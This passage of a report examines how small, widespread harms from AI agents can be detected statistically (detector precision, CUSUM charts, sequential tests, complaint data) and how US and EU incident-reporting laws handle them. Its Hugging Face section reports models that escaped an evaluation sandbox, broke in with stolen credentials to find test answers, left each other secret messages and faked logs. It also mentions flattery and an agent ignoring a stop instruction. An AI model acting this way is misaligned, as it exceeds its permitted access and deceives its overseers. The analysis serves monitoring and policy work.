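| Faulty | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are right, or fewer than 2 in every 100. In a test where half the trajectories were faulty, the same detector would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92. Here its F1 is 0.03. The general formula is:

**precision = recall × fault rate / (recall × fault rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − fault rate))**

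Researchers set the fault rate in a test, so *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that an F1 score from a benchmark reveals little about performance in real use. For example, when Naagarajan and Streif tested their detector on a set of runs where 87% had failed, 98% of its alarms were correct. They calculated that this share would fall to 25% if 5% of runs failed, and to 6% if 1% did.

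False alarms cost the billing company money. Suppose that in 1 session out of 1,000 the agent gets stuck and sends a customer the same invoice over and over. In a month's 50,000 sessions, the detector would catch 45 of the 50 loops and raise about 2,500 false alarms. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alarm, at $36 an hour, the reviews cost about $15,000, or $340 for each loop found. This may be worthwhile if a loop makes hundreds of customers cancel, but not if it only wastes a few minutes of one customer's time.

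The company could use a stricter alarm threshold, but it would then miss more faults. Advani chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a balanced set, which is too lenient where faults are rare. A second detector could also check the alarms. If it had the same error rates and made unrelated mistakes, about a quarter of the alarms it confirmed would be right, though two detectors built on similar models would probably share some mistakes. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such scores to decide which runs a person should review first. The company could still use the correction for a judge's errors to estimate how many faults there are, but not to tell which alarms are right.

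### Which patterns a single trajectory can reveal

These detectors work best when one victim suffers all the small harms, because one trajectory may then contain the whole pattern. An example is the agent that kept deleting a researcher's email after she told it to stop. Continuing without a reason is one of the faults TrajAD learns to recognise.

Methods that look for faults within one agent's task can't detect many independent agents wearing down a shared resource. Each promotional campaign that Sloan described did what its user wanted, so each agent's plan fit its task. These methods also can't detect an approaching tipping point, since the trajectory of an agent that saves a code change on GitHub doesn't show how close GitHub is to its limit. At most, they could stop a single agent from retrying a failed request forever.

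When one agent harms many people, detecting the harm from a single task depends on whether the agent's behaviour looks strange within that task. The Village's Christmas emails would probably have passed a check that compared the plan with the task, because the organisers had asked for as many acts of kindness as possible. The billing agent's overcharges are harder still to detect, because they are part of its normal work.

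### When every task is slightly wrong

Trajectory Guard learns what is normal from plans assumed to be good. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) points out that this assumption is rarely true in practice, because nobody knows beforehand which examples are faulty. If the billing company trained a similar detector on its sessions from before the update, most of which contain at least one overcharge, the detector would learn that an occasional overcharge is normal.

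A detector can still work when some of its good examples are actually bad. When Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs to the supposedly good ones until failures made up 30% of the total, a detector based on internal states worked as well as before, while one based on the text became noticeably worse. But most steps in those failed runs were normal and the failure still stood out, whereas an overcharge of $1.20 doesn't stand out when other sessions contain the same mistake.

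Refitting the detector can make this worse. Naagarajan and Streif also changed their agent's settings and found that refitting the detector to the agent's new successful runs restored most of the lost accuracy. Refitting makes sense after a harmless change. After the faulty billing update, however, it would make the detector treat the higher error rate as normal if the company counted a session as successful whenever the invoices went out.

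TrajAD and TACIT learn from labelled examples of good and bad trajectories, so they don't classify a fault as normal just because it is common. With the right labels, and with the contract terms in the trajectory, a detector of this type might recognise a wrong price. But the company would then get too many correct alarms, because even a perfect detector would flag most sessions, before and after the update, nearly always for an error of one or a few dollars.

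The company might reasonably set the alarm to flag only sessions with at least four overcharges. If the errors fall at random, this would flag 1.8% of sessions before the update and 6.4% after it. More than four-fifths of the overcharges would be in unflagged sessions, and a typical flagged session would contain about $5 of harm. The rise from 1.8% to 6.4% is good evidence that something has changed, but a reviewer who handles each alarm separately would not see it.

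## Finding a small rise in harm across many tasks

Anyone who kept a count would see that rise. Suppose the billing company has reviewers check 500 randomly chosen invoices a day, which takes nearly 17 hours of work and costs $600. They find an average of 5 overcharges a day before the update and 7.5 after it. Daily counts vary by chance, so the reviewers could find 8 overcharges in a day under either version of the model. They have to use counts from a series of days to judge whether the average has changed.

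### Counting over a fixed window

The simplest monitor compares the count for a fixed period with a limit. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces this method to Walter Shewhart's factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. A common limit is the usual count plus three standard deviations. For independent errors that average 5 a day, the standard deviation is about 2.2, the square root of 5, so the alarm sounds at 12 or more.

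On an ordinary day the chance of 12 or more errors is about 0.5%, so the company gets a false alarm roughly every six months. After the update the chance is about 8% a day, so the company waits 13 days on average for a real alarm. The rule is slow because it uses only one day's count at a time. Ten days in a row with 9 errors each would be strong evidence of a fault but would not trigger an alarm.

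A longer window evens out chance variation, but it delays the result and can mix days from before and after the change. Over a 30-day month the reviewers expect 150 errors, and the same three-standard-deviation rule sets the alarm at 187. If the update arrives on the 21st day, that month's total will be about 175, too low to trigger the alarm. The alarm will probably come at the end of the next month, 40 days after the update.

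### The cumulative sum

The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a better method in 1954, the cumulative-sum chart or *CUSUM*. It keeps a running total of how far each day's count exceeds an allowance, and never lets the total fall below zero:

**S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)**

Here x(t) is the number of errors found on day t, k is the allowance, and S(t) is the running total. An alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit, h. The allowance lies between the normal average and the higher average the company wants to detect, so the total tends to shrink while the average is normal and grow after it rises to the higher level. For counts like these, the best allowance is the difference between the two averages divided by the difference between their natural logarithms, which is 2.5 / ln(1.5), or about 6.2.

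With h set at 10, two weeks of invented counts might look like this. The update takes effect on day 6.

| Day | Errors in 500 invoices | Errors minus 6.2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 5 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | −3.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | +1.8 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 6 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 10 | +3.8 | 5.4 |
| 9 | 7 | +0.8 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 5 | −1.2 | 5.0 |
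| 11 | 9 | +2.8 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 8 | +1.8 | 9.6 |
| 13 | 7 | +0.8 | 10.4 (alarm) |

No day comes near the limit of 12, and day 10 looks normal. But S climbs by an average of 1.3 a day after the update and passes 10 on the eighth day. S was last at zero on day 5, which gives a rough date for the fault, so engineers would look first at whatever changed around then.

### Delay and false alarms

A lower limit would have given an earlier alarm, but also more false ones. A count of x errors is 1.5^(x − 6.17) times as likely with an average of 7.5 as with an average of 5. Adding up the excesses over the allowance is equivalent to multiplying these ratios, so an S of 10 means that the recent counts are about 1.5¹⁰, or 58, times as likely under the higher error rate. Halme and Koivunen give a general result that, if nothing changes, the average number of days to a false alarm is at least this ratio.

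| Limit h | Average time to a false alarm is at least | Typical delay after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 days | 4 days |
| 10 | 57 days | 8 days |
| 15 | 14 months | 12 days |
| 20 | 9 years | 15 days |

Doubling the limit roughly doubles the delay in detecting a rise in harm, but it squares the guaranteed interval between false alarms. Waiting a few more days therefore prevents a great many false alarms.

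The guarantee is cautious. Rogerson and Yamada's *Approaches to Syndromic Surveillance When Data Consist of Small Regional Counts* gives an approximation for the average time between false alarms in bell-curve data, 2(eᵃ − a − 1), where a is the limit in standard deviations plus 1.166. It assumes an allowance half a standard deviation above the average, close to the one used here. A limit of 10 errors is 4.47 standard deviations, so a is 5.64 and the formula gives about 550 days. The real interval is probably shorter, because small counts produce more unusually high days than a bell curve does. A company that needed an exact figure would have to simulate it.

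If the error rates before and after a change are known, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms. But *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls the assumption that they are known "extremely oversimplified". If the update had raised the average only from 5 to 6, S would tend to shrink, because 6 is still below the allowance. To detect that change with the same guarantee of 57 days, the company would need an allowance of about 5.5 and a limit of about 22, and would wait about six weeks for the alarm.

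Checking costs $219,000 a year. The faulty update causes about $8,000 in extra overcharges if it is caught after eight days, compared with $360,000 if it goes unnoticed for a year. Catching one such fault a year would justify the expense if the company counted its customers' losses as its own. If it keeps the overcharges, it has little financial reason to pay for the reviewers.

### One chart or many

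Suppose the update affects only one kind of discount, which appears on 2% of invoices. The error rate on those invoices then rises from 1% to 26%. The daily sample includes about ten of them, but the reviewers would find an average of 2.6 errors a day among them instead of 0.1, and a separate chart for that discount would trigger an alarm within a day or two.

Pooling can completely hide a smaller local fault. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a mild decline in quality that affected only one topic. Separate monitors for each topic detected the decline, but a monitor that pooled all topics never did, even when an accurate judge model scored 30% of the items.

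Pooling helps detect a rise that is widespread but small in each place. Rogerson and Yamada ran CUSUM charts on visits to Boston clinics for lower respiratory infections, one for each of 287 small districts. A typical district had about one case every nine days. In 1999 the city-wide average rose by about 10%, from 33.4 to 36.8 cases a day, and 58 of the charts raised an alarm at some point. When the researchers combined each district's cases with its neighbours', 173 charts raised an alarm.

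Running many charts also raises the chance of a false alarm. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 303 days to 5%, Rogerson and Yamada set each chart to average about 1.7 million days between false alarms. An interval this long doesn't require an extreme limit, because the interval grows quickly as the limit rises. If the billing company ran 50 charts like the one above, raising the limit from 10 to about 20 would roughly preserve its original guarantee.

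### Tests that allow constant checking

Even if nothing changes, a CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm. A company may want a firmer answer to one question, such as whether last week's update made the agent worse, and may want to check the results every day until it knows.

An ordinary significance test isn't designed for repeated checks as data arrive. It calculates how likely data at least as extreme as those observed would be if nothing had changed, and typically reports a change if that probability is below 5%. The 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single test on a sample whose size the company fixed in advance, and each further test adds to the risk. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, point out that someone who tests after every observation and stops at the first "significant" result will eventually get one, even if nothing has changed. By 10,000 observations,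 the risk can be more than double the intended 5%. Li found that, in the monitoring of judge models, repeating an ordinary test on the most recent data after each new observation caused false alarms in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

Sequential tests avoid this problem, and a bet shows how. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the billing agent's error rate is 1.5%, against a bookmaker who offers fair odds for a rate of 1%. Each wrong invoice multiplies the gambler's money by 0.015/0.01, or 1.5. Each correct one multiplies it by 0.985/0.99, or about 0.995. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

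**0.01 × 1.5 + 0.99 × 0.995 = 1**

The gambler then can't expect to gain, no matter when they stop. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 in such a game is at most 1 in 20. So the company can check the gambler's money after every invoice and report a change if it reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of ever raising a false alarm. If the rate really is 1.5%, this takes about 2,700 invoices, or between five and six days.

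*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compares the two approaches in 1,000 simulated surveys with no real effect. When results were checked after every ten respondents, up to 2,500, ordinary tests produced far more false alarms than they should, while the sequential version kept the false alarm rate below 5%. Nobody knows the new error rate in advance, so Johari and colleagues in effect spread the bet over many possible sizes of change. Their method has run on a commercial platform for testing websites since 2015.

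The gambler does badly if the fault arrives late. After a month of billing at the old error rate, less than a millionth of the original dollar would typically be left, and winning back the losses would take nearly four weeks after the update. CUSUM is the same game, except that the gambler's money is reset to one dollar whenever it falls below that. The resets stop earlier losses from delaying detection, but they also mean CUSUM can't limit the risk of a false alarm forever. A company that knows when it updated its model can start a new sequential test that day and keep a CUSUM running for changes it doesn't know about.

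### Complaints as evidence

In the methods described so far, the company does the checking. Customers can also supply evidence, but a single complaint is weak evidence, and nobody knows how many people had the same problem and didn't report it. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose a sequential test that doesn't need that number. It checks whether any group makes up a larger share of the complaints than of the system's users.

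The test requires each group's share of users as an input. As each report arrives, the test updates a separate bet for every group against the claim that the group's share of reports is at most β times its share of users. With more groups, each bet has to win more before the test flags its group, which limits the risk of flagging any group wrongly. The basic version assumes that reports are independent draws from an unchanging source, though the researchers say they can relax this assumption.

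A group can also be over-represented because its members complain more readily. The researchers therefore assume that no group's number of reports per case of harm is more than b times the average. A flagged group's risk of harm is then at least β/b times the average. Suppose low-income customers with a discount make up 4% of the billing company's customers but 12% of its complaints, a factor of 3. If they are at most 1.5 times as likely as others to report an error, their risk of an overcharge is at least twice the average. The company can't confirm the figure of 1.5 from the complaints, so it has to get it from another source.

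Dai and colleagues first tried this on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports from VAERS, the US government's database of suspected vaccine side effects, and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β set at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk. However, the researchers knew which side effect to look for, while a real monitor would have had to watch many side effects at once or wait for doctors to suspect one.

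Their other experiment used American mortgage applications from 2019, in which some groups with healthy finances were refused loans unusually often. No complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them from about 183,000 refused applicants in 115 groups. They varied who complained, from mostly people with healthy finances to mostly people without.

| Over-representation tested (β) | Reports needed, on average |
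|---|---|
| 1.2 | 403 to 638 |
| 1.4 | 718 to 1,542 |
| 1.6 | 1,688 to 4,157 |
| 1.8 | 4,629 to about 16,400 |

The low figures come from the simulations in which people with poor finances complained most. Bad reporting therefore made the alarm come sooner, but it could also make the alarm less trustworthy. On those same complaints, the groups flagged first by a faster test, based on an approximation and run at a β of 1.6, had a true risk only 5% above normal on average. The betting test did better, and the groups it flagged first had at least 1.65 times the average risk.

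This method detects harm only when it falls unevenly across groups. If the billing update affects all customers alike, each group's share of the complaints stays the same, and the test won't detect the harm even if the number of complaints doubles. To detect that increase, the company would need to run a CUSUM on the total number of complaints.

### From complaints to action

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, a follow-up position paper by Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), sets out what a permanent system for AI complaints would require. People affected by a specific AI system would submit reports, an administrator would combine them over time, and certain patterns would lead to action. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI. Existing AI incident databases mostly collect separate news events about many systems, which makes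 it hard to learn much about any one of them.

Their main example of informal reporting is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users and endorse their delusions. Users posted examples on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Flattery is easy to notice and funny to share, but the researchers warn that examples of many serious faults would never spread this way.

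It also matters who collects the reports. The company that runs the AI knows when it changed the model and can reverse the change, but it may ignore what it finds. An outside group can bring public or legal pressure, but it may run out of money and sees only what people send in. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has an enormous number of complaints, but it forwards each one to the financial company concerned and focuses on settling them individually. VAERS is closer to what the paper recommends, because officials watch it for vaccine side effects that are reported unusually often.

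### Customers who never complain

A CUSUM with the settings used above sounds an alarm after nearly 60 wrong invoices have been reported following the update, whether the reports come from reviewers or complaints. The reviewers find that many in about eight days. If the company relies on complaints instead, and one wrong invoice in 1,000 leads to a complaint, it receives 75 complaints a month after the update and the alarm takes a little over three weeks. If only one in 100,000 leads to a complaint, the alarm takes more than six years.

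Complaint rates also change for reasons unrelated to billing. A newspaper article about overcharging could double the number of complaints, and a tedious new complaint form could halve it. Asking for more reports still misses people who never compare their bill with their contract, and users of a coding agent who never learn that it didn't run the tests.

The company can replace complaints with checks that don't depend on victims. Random sampling is the most dependable, because an unnoticed error is as likely to enter the sample as a noticed one. Li describes a cheaper method, where a weak judge model scores every item and a strong one scores a random sample to correct the weak judge's mistakes. In simulations, this detected a local drop in quality at about a third of the cost of using the strong judge on everything. The company could also set up test accounts whose correct bills it already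 knows.

Outsiders can collect records instead of complaints. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* cites FairFare, a system through which ride-hailing drivers share data about their pay. A driver doesn't need to know that a particular fare was too low, because the comparison happens after many drivers have shared their figures. According to the paper, the results directly affected legislation. Customers could share their invoices in the same way, although someone would have to persuade them to do so when each may have lost only a dollar.

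### Wrong ideas of normal

As with the detectors for single tasks, the baseline may already contain the fault. The billing company's chart will never flag the $60,000 a month in overcharges from before the update, and a chart started a month after the update would have missed the whole $90,000. Finding this harm requires comparing charges with the correct prices and setting a tolerance for the total in advance.

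A fault can also grow gradually. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) notes that slow drift can escape any measure with a short memory, because each step looks much like the one before. It uses a CUSUM to add up the small shifts. But a CUSUM works only if the baseline stays fixed. Suppose the average number of errors rises by 0.05 a day. With the baseline fixed at 5, the CUSUM would raise an alarm after about six weeks. If the company instead compares each day with the average of the previous 30, the baseline rises too. It stays less than one error behind the current average, which is within the allowance, so the error rate could climb for months without a clear alarm.

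A fixed baseline can raise alarms over innocent changes. Rogerson and Yamada let the expected number of infections vary with the month and with weekends, and measured departures from that forecast. In *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee found that a CUSUM of forecast errors clearly outperformed three widely used methods of disease surveillance in every scenario they tried, with and without seasonal cycles. A poor forecast, however, may set off alarms even when harm has not risen.

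A change in the mix of work can raise the overall error rate even when the agent has not become worse. Suppose an agent gets 3% of business invoices and 0.5% of household invoices wrong, and a fifth of all invoices go to businesses. The overall error rate is 1%. If the business share doubles, the overall rate rises to 1.5%, although the agent is no worse at either kind. A change in the mix can also hide a decline in the agent's work, which is more dangerous. If both error rates rise by half while the business share falls to 4%, the overall rate drops to 0.9%. Charting the two kinds of invoice separately solves both problems. The company should still keep the combined count, because customers lose the extra money whether the agent got worse or only took on harder work.

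A judge model can change as well. Suppose the company uses the judge described earlier, which wrongly flags 1% of correct invoices, and an update to the judge raises that to 1.4%. The share of flagged invoices then rises from 1.8% to 2.2%, almost the same effect as the faulty billing update. To detect such changes, Li has the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of examples labelled by humans. The billing agent can't affect those scores, so if they move, the judge has changed. In Li's tests, this method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs where one version of Google's Gemini replaced another, and in 110 of 120 runs where the judge received stricter instructions. The fixed examples have to reveal the change quickly, or the main monitor will raise an alarm first and the company may withdraw a billing update that has nothing wrong with it.

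### Harm spread over several firms

Suppose ten smaller companies together send the same invoices, using the same faulty model, and each checks 50 a day. After the update, each finds an average of 0.75 errors a day instead of 0.5, and needs about 75 days to detect the change. If they pooled their results, they could detect it in about eight days.

The ten companies might not have to share their invoices. Halme and Koivunen describe a method in which each site keeps its own CUSUM and sends only the current total to a centre, which raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit. The method also works if the change reaches the sites at different times. The limit would have to be higher than for a single chart, because chance variation at the ten companies also adds up. A regulator or the model's developer could act as the centre, but each company would reveal whether its own errors were rising,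 and few would volunteer that to a regulator that might fine them.

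## What AI incident-reporting rules catch and miss

Few companies would volunteer such figures, so some governments have begun to require reports of AI incidents. The legislators who wrote these rules were mostly thinking of catastrophes. Whether the rules also cover harm spread across many small events depends on their wording, especially on whether they require anyone to add those events together.

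### California's two definitions

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train *frontier models*, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest of these companies must publish plans for managing *catastrophic risk*, and all of them must report any *critical safety incident*. The two terms are easy to confuse because the definition of a critical safety incident refers to catastrophic risk.

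The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

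There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

| What happens | Harm required before the developer must report |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), changes them or steals them | A death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm from that catastrophe |
| The developer loses control of the model | A death or bodily injury |
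| The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

An incident can be reportable without reaching the figures of 50 people or $1 billion. One injury can be enough, and deception of the developer can be reportable even if no one is injured. But a purely financial loss counts only as part of a catastrophe. The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

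The billing agent's overcharges fail this test for several reasons. The billing company did not train the model, so it has no duty to report. The model's developer has that duty but doesn't see the invoices. At $1.08 million a year, the overcharges would take more than 900 years to reach $1 billion. An honest billing error also isn't theft, because theft requires intent.

SB 53 wasn't written to deal with overcharging, which consumer law already covers, but its words "a single incident" matter more when harm is both widely spread and enormous. If an unsupervised agent repeated the card fraud that the FTC halted, but took $9 from each of 120 million cards, the total would be $1.08 billion, and the charges would be theft if a human made them. The model's developer would have to report the fraud if it counted as one incident, but not if each charge were a separate incident. SB 53 neither defines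 "incident" nor includes a rule for adding incidents together. Treating the fraud as one incident seems the more natural reading, because there is one agent and one plan. That reading is much less natural if a thousand unrelated fraudsters each set an agent to steal $1.08 million, although the public loses just as much.

### The Hugging Face breach

California's rule had its first prominent test within months. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems with more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours. (This figure is unrelated to the 17,000 posts on the German wiki.) Days later, OpenAI said its own models had carried out the intrusion.

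KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account of the incident. The company was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment whose only connection to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers and broke in, partly by using stolen credentials.

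In California's view, OpenAI did not have to report the hack to the state. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives these reports. Jonathan Snow, one of its deputy directors, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

An aggregation rule would not have changed this answer, because the officials were already treating the 17,000 actions as one event. The event still did not qualify because SB 53 counts a break-in or stolen data only if death, injury or catastrophe follows. A law can therefore miss an incident because it counts events one at a time or because it leaves out the kind of harm they caused, and each problem needs its own fix.

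Deception of the developer is the category closest to the breach, and the state's view on this point is open to argument. The law excludes only evaluations designed to provoke such deception. KQED says this covers the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that evaluation was designed to measure hacking. Mission Local reports that a later METR investigation found the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. METR's report came out in late August, after Snow had testified. OpenAI could still argue that the deception did not show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer makes that judgement first because it decides whether to file a report.

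OpenAI then became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It would define these incidents as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. This definition would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but probably not the posts on the German wiki, which was open to the public, and certainly not billing errors.

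A spokesperson for the governor told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires a state department to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but only for the terms that determine which models and developers the law covers. The review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, so any change to that definition will have to start outside that review.

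OpenAI had no duty to report the hack, but it still faced legal action. In November, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

### New York and Illinois

Two other states have copied California's definitions. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, the same "single incident" wording and the same four kinds of reportable event.

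New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. The 72 hours can start before the developer has reached a conclusion, as soon as it learns enough facts to support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay a report by prolonging its investigation. The rule does little about diffuse harm, because a company that never adds up its small errors won't learn those facts.

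Under New York's law, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may impose "additional reporting or publication requirements" by regulation, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could perhaps use this power to add an aggregation rule without waiting for the legislature. But given the law's purpose, it is doubtful that the power extends to harm far below a catastrophe.

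Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. The engrossed version of its bill, which includes amendments, also requires the harm to come from a single incident. Developers will have 72 hours to notify the state's emergency agency and attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

Illinois is also the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. An auditor could find that a developer had failed to report a catastrophe, but has no reason to look for harm that the law doesn't cover. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all of them. If so,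 that standard now includes the wording "a single incident".

### The EU's rule for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold for reporting. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used for recruitment or credit scoring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The EU postponed its rules for these systems in July 2026, so the duty will begin on 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

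Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition sets no minimum number of victims or sum of money, so much depends on how authorities interpret "serious". In September 2025 the European Commission published its proposed interpretation, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*. The draft is unfinished, with dots in brackets in place of some examples, and a final version could settle some of the doubts below differently.

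The item on fundamental rights is the only one without the word "serious". Read literally, it could cover a recruitment system rejecting a single applicant because of her sex. But the draft would require a report only if the infringement interferes significantly with people's rights "on a large scale". One of its examples is a credit scoring system that excludes people living in certain neighbourhoods.

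Discrimination of this kind is often hard to see in a single case, because a rejected applicant doesn't know what happened to the others. The number of victims helps make this harm reportable, which is unusual among these rules. But the draft does not define how many people make a large scale, or over what period a provider should count them, so a provider could believe for a long time that it had not reached the threshold.

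The property damage test fits diffuse harm less well. Under the draft, damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and it should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. This works for a wrecked machine but makes little sense for a sum of money. However, a footnote recommends that any assessment of seriousness generally consider "the scale and scope of the harm" as well as its monetary value. A regulator could rely on this footnote to count many small losses together.

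Article 73 would not apply to the billing agent, because billing is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. If it were, the faulty update might count as a malfunction, since the draft gives "significant drops in accuracy" as an example, although a fall from 99% to 98.5% may not be significant. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mentions both property and consumer protection, but losing $1.20 is hardly a significant interference with either. If billing were listed and the agent misread a discount used mostly by one ethnic group, however, the company might have to report a large-scale infringement of rights, even for the same total loss of $90,000 a month.

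The draft also deals poorly with harm from many sources. It treats an incident as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The faulty update meets this test, but the individual code changes that overloaded GitHub in August don't, because removing any one of them would have made no difference. Researchers from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds work on how AI systems interact, have criticised the draft for assuming that an incident comes from one system, when some harm arises from several agents interacting.

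### Widespread infringements

Another term in the AI Act looks much better suited to diffuse harm. Article 3(61) defines a *widespread infringement* as an act or omission that breaks EU law protecting individuals and harms, or is likely to harm, their collective interests in several countries. One version of the definition covers infringements that have common features, such as the same unlawful practice, and that the same operator commits at the same time in at least three member states. This is close to an aggregation rule because it includes a test for linking infringements and a minimum number of countries, without requiring a minimum loss for any one person.

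The draft first states that Article 73 applies to "serious incidents and widespread infringements", which suggests that either is enough. Later it states that a provider must report a widespread infringement under Article 73 only if it is also a serious incident. On this reading, a widespread infringement only shortens the deadline for reporting a serious incident. The provider of a high-risk system normally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died, but only two if the incident is also a widespread infringement.

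If the billing company overcharged customers in ten member states in breach of EU consumer law, its errors would fit the definition of a widespread infringement fairly well, but the extra condition would still exclude them. A practical argument for the condition is that, without it, a provider might have two days to report a trivial breach in three countries but 15 days to report someone's serious injury. The Commission could have avoided this by setting a minimum for total harm instead, which large numbers of small harms could together have met.

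### General-purpose models and the OECD definition

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has separately required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The draft guidance does not cover this duty. It could matter for diffuse harm because one developer's model may run inside thousands of companies' agents, so the developer is well placed to notice a fault they share. If the developer supplied the billing company's faulty update, other customers may have had the same problem. But the harm must still be one of the four serious kinds, and the developer would learn of the overcharges only if someone told it.

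The OECD's definition of an incident, which includes a "series of events", is the broadest of these. It covers harm from "one or more AI systems", which could include many agents at once, and it counts harm to property or communities. The billing agent's year of overcharges is a series of events, involves a malfunction and costs people money, so it is an incident, though presumably not a serious one.

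The Commission says it wants to align its rules with the OECD's wherever possible, and a footnote in the draft quotes the OECD's full definition. The main text shortens it to "an event", which omits the words most useful for counting small harms together. Even the full definition doesn't specify which events belong to the same series, and nobody is legally required to report something merely because it meets that definition.

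### A test on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether rules like these would work on real cases. They designed a procedure for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, drawing on AI laws and on reporting systems in fields such as public health and finance. The procedure has eight criteria:

| Criterion | Question |
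|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did an AI system help to cause the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for instance because it is military? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights leak, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other incidents in a set period? If so, assess them together. |
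| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach at least Level 4 ("severe") out of 5? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require international coordination? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere? |

An incident is classed as "escalate" if it meets the criteria for immediate escalation, or if it is both severe and spreading across borders. A less severe incident that still reveals a wider risk is classed as "alert", and the rest are classed as "discard". The researchers worked through ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

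| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code | Alert |
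| Police stopped an alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
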